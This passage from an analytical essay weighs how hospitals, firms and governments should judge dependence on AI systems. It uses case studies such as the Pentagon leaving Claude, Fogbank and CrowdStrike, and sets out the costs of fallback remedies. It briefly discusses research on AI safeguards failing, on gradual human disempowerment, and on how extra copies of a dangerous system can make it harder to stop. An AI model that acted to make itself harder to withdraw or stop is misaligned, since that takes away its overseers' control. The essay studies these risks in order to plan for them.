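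| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Help from unaffected neighbours | No | Faulty file | Paper procedures, a few technicians | Two days on average for German firms | No, if run for one organisation at a time |
| Polish endoscopy centres | Doctors' unaided detection, possibly | Yes, because of a trial | Days with the AI off | The same doctors, unaided | Unknown | Perhaps, after months of data |
| Finnish accounting firm | Knowledge of tax depreciation | No | Firm replaced its software | Old files, the supplier's advice | About two years or more | No |
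| Fogbank | Knowledge of how to make it | Partly: the agency knew its experts had left | Need for new material | An alternative material, not ready | About eight years, including a new plant | Yes |
| Pentagon and Claude | Ability to change supplier | Suppliers known, switching time not | Presidential order | Rival models, not all ready | About seven months | Yes |
| Cursor and OpenAI | Access to one supplier's models | Share of use known | Supplier's notice, later reversed | Claude, Grok and others | Moments for most users, unknown for automated work | Probably not, and for most users rightly |
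| EU banks | Ability to work without an IT provider | Contracts yes, staff skill no | A provider failing or leaving | Few, for the largest providers | Unknown | In part |

The test would clearly have flagged Ohio, Fogbank and the Pentagon, but in all three cases somebody already had the information. FirstEnergy had the software, the Pentagon could count its suppliers, and GAO found that the NNSA had a plan for Fogbank but didn't carry it out effectively. Another warning might have changed nothing, and a verifier would have helped only if its rejection had stopped the organization from going ahead. For Fogbank, that would have had to happen in the 1990s, before the plant closed.

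The test works best for grids because operators can measure currents and voltages and list the components that might fail. Even so, the Spanish grid passed the test and then collapsed. Organisations measure human knowledge much less often, and only the Polish centres had figures for unaided skill. Where many organisations shared a component, a check on any single organisation would have found little wrong.

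Recovery took days when people had to restore equipment, months when they had to change supplier, and years when they had to relearn something. Nine cases are too few to make this a rule, and the NNSA had to build a factory as well as relearn a process. But the pattern suggests that a single recovery limit wouldn't suit every kind of dependency. Slow recoveries can still be complete. In a reply quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA said its new Fogbank was at least as good as the original, although the agency had a strong interest in saying so.

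### False alarms

People know about most of these cases because something went wrong. The cases can therefore show what the test would miss, but not how often it would reject a system that people were right to use.

Incident records don't fill this gap. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, used three language models to search 1,339 reported AI incidents for overreliance, meaning reliance on a system without adequate checking. But a system that works well produces no incident to report, however much people depend on it.

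Refusing insulin, vaccination programmes or electricity would do far more harm than accepting them. The crudest withdrawal test would still rule out all three, because it rejects any system whose loss would do great harm.

A person with type 1 diabetes who loses access to insulin may die within weeks. But before insulin existed, most people with the disease died within a few years of diagnosis. Someone who loses their supply after twenty years is no worse off than if they had never had it, so insulin isn't a dependency in the sense that matters here, and a test with the right acceptable level would clear it. (Hospitals should still keep a stock.)

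Vaccination is more complicated because stopping it can lead to a year with more deaths than if it had never begun, even when it saves lives overall. Suppose a town has 1,000 births a year and, without vaccination, every child catches a disease that kills one in 500, or two a year. The town vaccinates all its children for thirty years, which saves 60 lives, and then stops. The disease stays away for ten years, then infects all 10,000 unvaccinated children in one year and kills 20 of them. A test that counted only that year's deaths would find 20 instead of two, but over the forty years the town has had 20 deaths instead of 80.

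The withdrawal test leaves out the benefits people received before the system failed or was withdrawn. People deciding whether to accept a dependency have to count those benefits, because otherwise they would refuse the vaccine.

Towns that have had electricity for a century depend on it. They no longer have gas lamps or hand pumps, so losing electricity for good would leave them worse off than if they had never had it. They are still right to use it, because the gains are enormous and outages are short. A hospital with a generator and a week's fuel would pass a test simulating a four-day outage like the one in 2003.

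### Relying on specialists

Some people would extend this reasoning to AI. Most of us can't bake good bread or repair a car, and we rely on people who can. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that people have been losing skills to technology since they began cooking with fire. As societies specialised, individuals lost skills but groups became more capable. Keeping up an obsolete skill also takes time that people could spend learning a useful one.

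The hospital's numbers support this view if the supply is reliable. With an AI system that reads 95 of the 100 weekly scans correctly instead of the doctors' 90, two years of full delegation bring 520 extra correct readings. If the system then disappeared, the doctors would make about 3,300 more mistakes while they relearned than they would have made had the hospital never bought it. At that point, the gain outweighs the expected loss if the chance of a withdrawal is below about 16%. A supplier that leaves once in fifty years is well within that. (The rates of forgetting and relearning behind the 3,300 are, as before, weakly supported.)

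A hospital that stops baking its own bread can rely on a baker, but if AI reads every scan in every hospital, there is no specialist to turn to. Staff may learn to operate the system instead, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research in which knowledge of the software made up for lost knowledge of the task. That new knowledge is of little use once the system is withdrawn. Staff may also remain answerable for work they no longer understand. Accountants, for example, are legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare, and in extreme cases can go to prison for misconduct.

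Ibrahim and colleagues explain why calculators are a poor comparison for language models. Losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Language models make more mistakes, and people use them for writing, judgement and critical reasoning, skills they also need for other decisions. Models will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but the breadth of these skills will still matter because people need judgement to decide whether to trust a model in the first place.

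*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) takes a position between these two. It argues that people needn't be able to reproduce an AI system's work unaided, and that to expect this is to misunderstand specialisation. But they should be familiar enough with the work's goals, reasons and alternatives, and with how to repair mistakes, to hold it to account. A hospital manager, for example, needn't read scans but should know what counts as a bad reading and who else could do the job. This standard is sensible for the manager but not enough for the hospital as a whole, because somebody still has to read the scans when the system stops.

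### Keeping a way out

A more demanding view accepts a dependency only if people could cope if the system were withdrawn. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give the best reason for this view in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI safeguards might fail. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off but no workable alternative. They therefore judge control by whether people could reverse the delegation in practice. The Pentagon, for example, had full authority to drop Claude but took seven months to do it.

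Under this view, people don't have to trust the supplier, and they can enjoy the system's benefits as long as they maintain a way to stop using it. But keeping that option open takes resources every year, and the system may never be withdrawn.

The electricity case also shows a weakness in the view. People can survive four days without power but not six months, so a regulator has to decide how long a withdrawal to prepare for. That depends on what the regulator thinks is likely, which could be badly wrong. In 2025, for example, few people would have advised a government agency to prepare for a president banning its AI supplier.

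The regulator has to judge how long a loss would last, but doesn't have to foresee its cause. Grid operators, for example, test for the loss of a line whatever the cause. For electricity, more than a century of outages provides a guide to how long a loss might last. No such record exists for AI suppliers, and one that goes bankrupt may never resume service. Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to test for permanent loss.

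### When dependencies accumulate

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats dependency on AI as different in kind from dependency on electricity. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and thought. If AI supplies both, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if they can still vote and choose what to buy. Institutions then have less reason to invest in human skills, and a loss of influence in one area can lead to losses in the others.

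The hospital shows how this could work on a small scale. Its managers have to listen to fifteen doctors who object to an unsafe rule, because the hospital can't run without them. Once AI reads all the scans, the managers can ignore the objection, even if the AI is never withdrawn. This could happen even in a hospital that passes a withdrawal test, because doctors who keep up their skills as a reserve have less influence than doctors the hospital needs every day.

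Accumulation also undermines recovery plans, because the neighbour, staffing agency and bank that the hospital would turn to may all rely on the same AI model. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this kind of shared failure from one that spreads from service to service, and warn that both can happen together.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone doesn't make people permanently powerless. People would also have to lose meaningful influence and then every realistic way of regaining it, and each of these steps needs its own evidence. They don't estimate how likely this is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, similarly says that deferring to AI isn't harmful in itself. But it suggests that problems could start while people are still working, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if what the teams produce reflects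 human values less well.

Jedlička (2026) makes the most forceful criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that their account has society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas people have often interpreted, fought over and redirected new technologies. Even the expectation of powerful AI could change events, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. He therefore expects conflict and reversals rather than a steady decline.

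Jedlička is right that a forecast is incomplete if it leaves out opposition. But he offers historical parallels rather than evidence that opposition would succeed, and his own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, which makes reversal harder. People also need to see a harm before they oppose it. The Finnish accountants complained after the software had gone, when it was too late to keep their skills. If patients did force a hospital to switch off its AI, the hospital would still need people who could read the scans without it.

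The cases in the table are too small to settle whether society as a whole could lose control in this way. The Pentagon, for example, did manage to leave a supplier, though with difficulty. The cases do support judging a dependency by what surrounds it. A hospital can reasonably let AI read most of its scans if neighbouring hospitals still employ people who can read them. The same decision is much riskier for the last hospital in the region with such people, even if its own gains and losses look the same.

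### What the remedies cost

Sienicki and Sienicki name three things that make it easier to stop a system: independent fallbacks, people who have kept their expertise, and transition procedures that someone has tested. The hospital could turn these into four remedies:

| Remedy | Main cost | What it protects against | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice | Staff time every week | Loss of AI from every supplier | Too little practice, or nobody to check it |
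| Second supplier | Connecting, testing and approving another system | One supplier leaving | A flaw or ban that affects both |
| Stored manual procedures | A few days a year to write them and try them out | Steps that nobody remembers | Staff can't follow them, or a step is missing |
| Phased removal | Months of paying for the system while staff relearn | Loss of service during a planned exit | Withdrawal without warning |

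Written procedures are the cheapest option, and the hospital should start with them because trying them out also shows which skills are missing. But they can't replace those skills. A doctor may learn from a manual in what order to examine a scan, but needs practice to recognise a small bleed.

Practice costs much more. Reading 51 scans a week at ten minutes each would take the hospital's doctors eight and a half hours, which is about a fifth of one full-time job, or 34 minutes per doctor if all fifteen shared it equally. AI can make some practice more useful, for instance by asking learners to explain a step before they get feedback, as *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* suggests. Of the four remedies, only practice keeps people able to do the work if every AI system becomes unavailable, so it deserves most of the money where a mistake could kill someone.

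A second supplier, if it is independent of the first, is the best protection for a company that could tolerate slower work but not a sudden change of terms. However, Sienicki and Sienicki say that extra copies of a dangerous system can make it harder to stop.

Phased removal is well worth doing when it is possible. After 20 weeks of full delegation, a sudden withdrawal would leave the hospital 291 correct readings short. The hospital could avoid nearly all of that shortfall by keeping the system for another 26 weeks to check the doctors' readings, which would require half a year's fees and some of the doctors' time. This works only if the hospital controls the withdrawal date. The CrowdStrike outage and the blackouts came without warning, and Cursor had 76 days' warning. The Finnish firm chose its own date and could have kept the old software running while its accountants relearned the work,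 but it didn't know they needed to.
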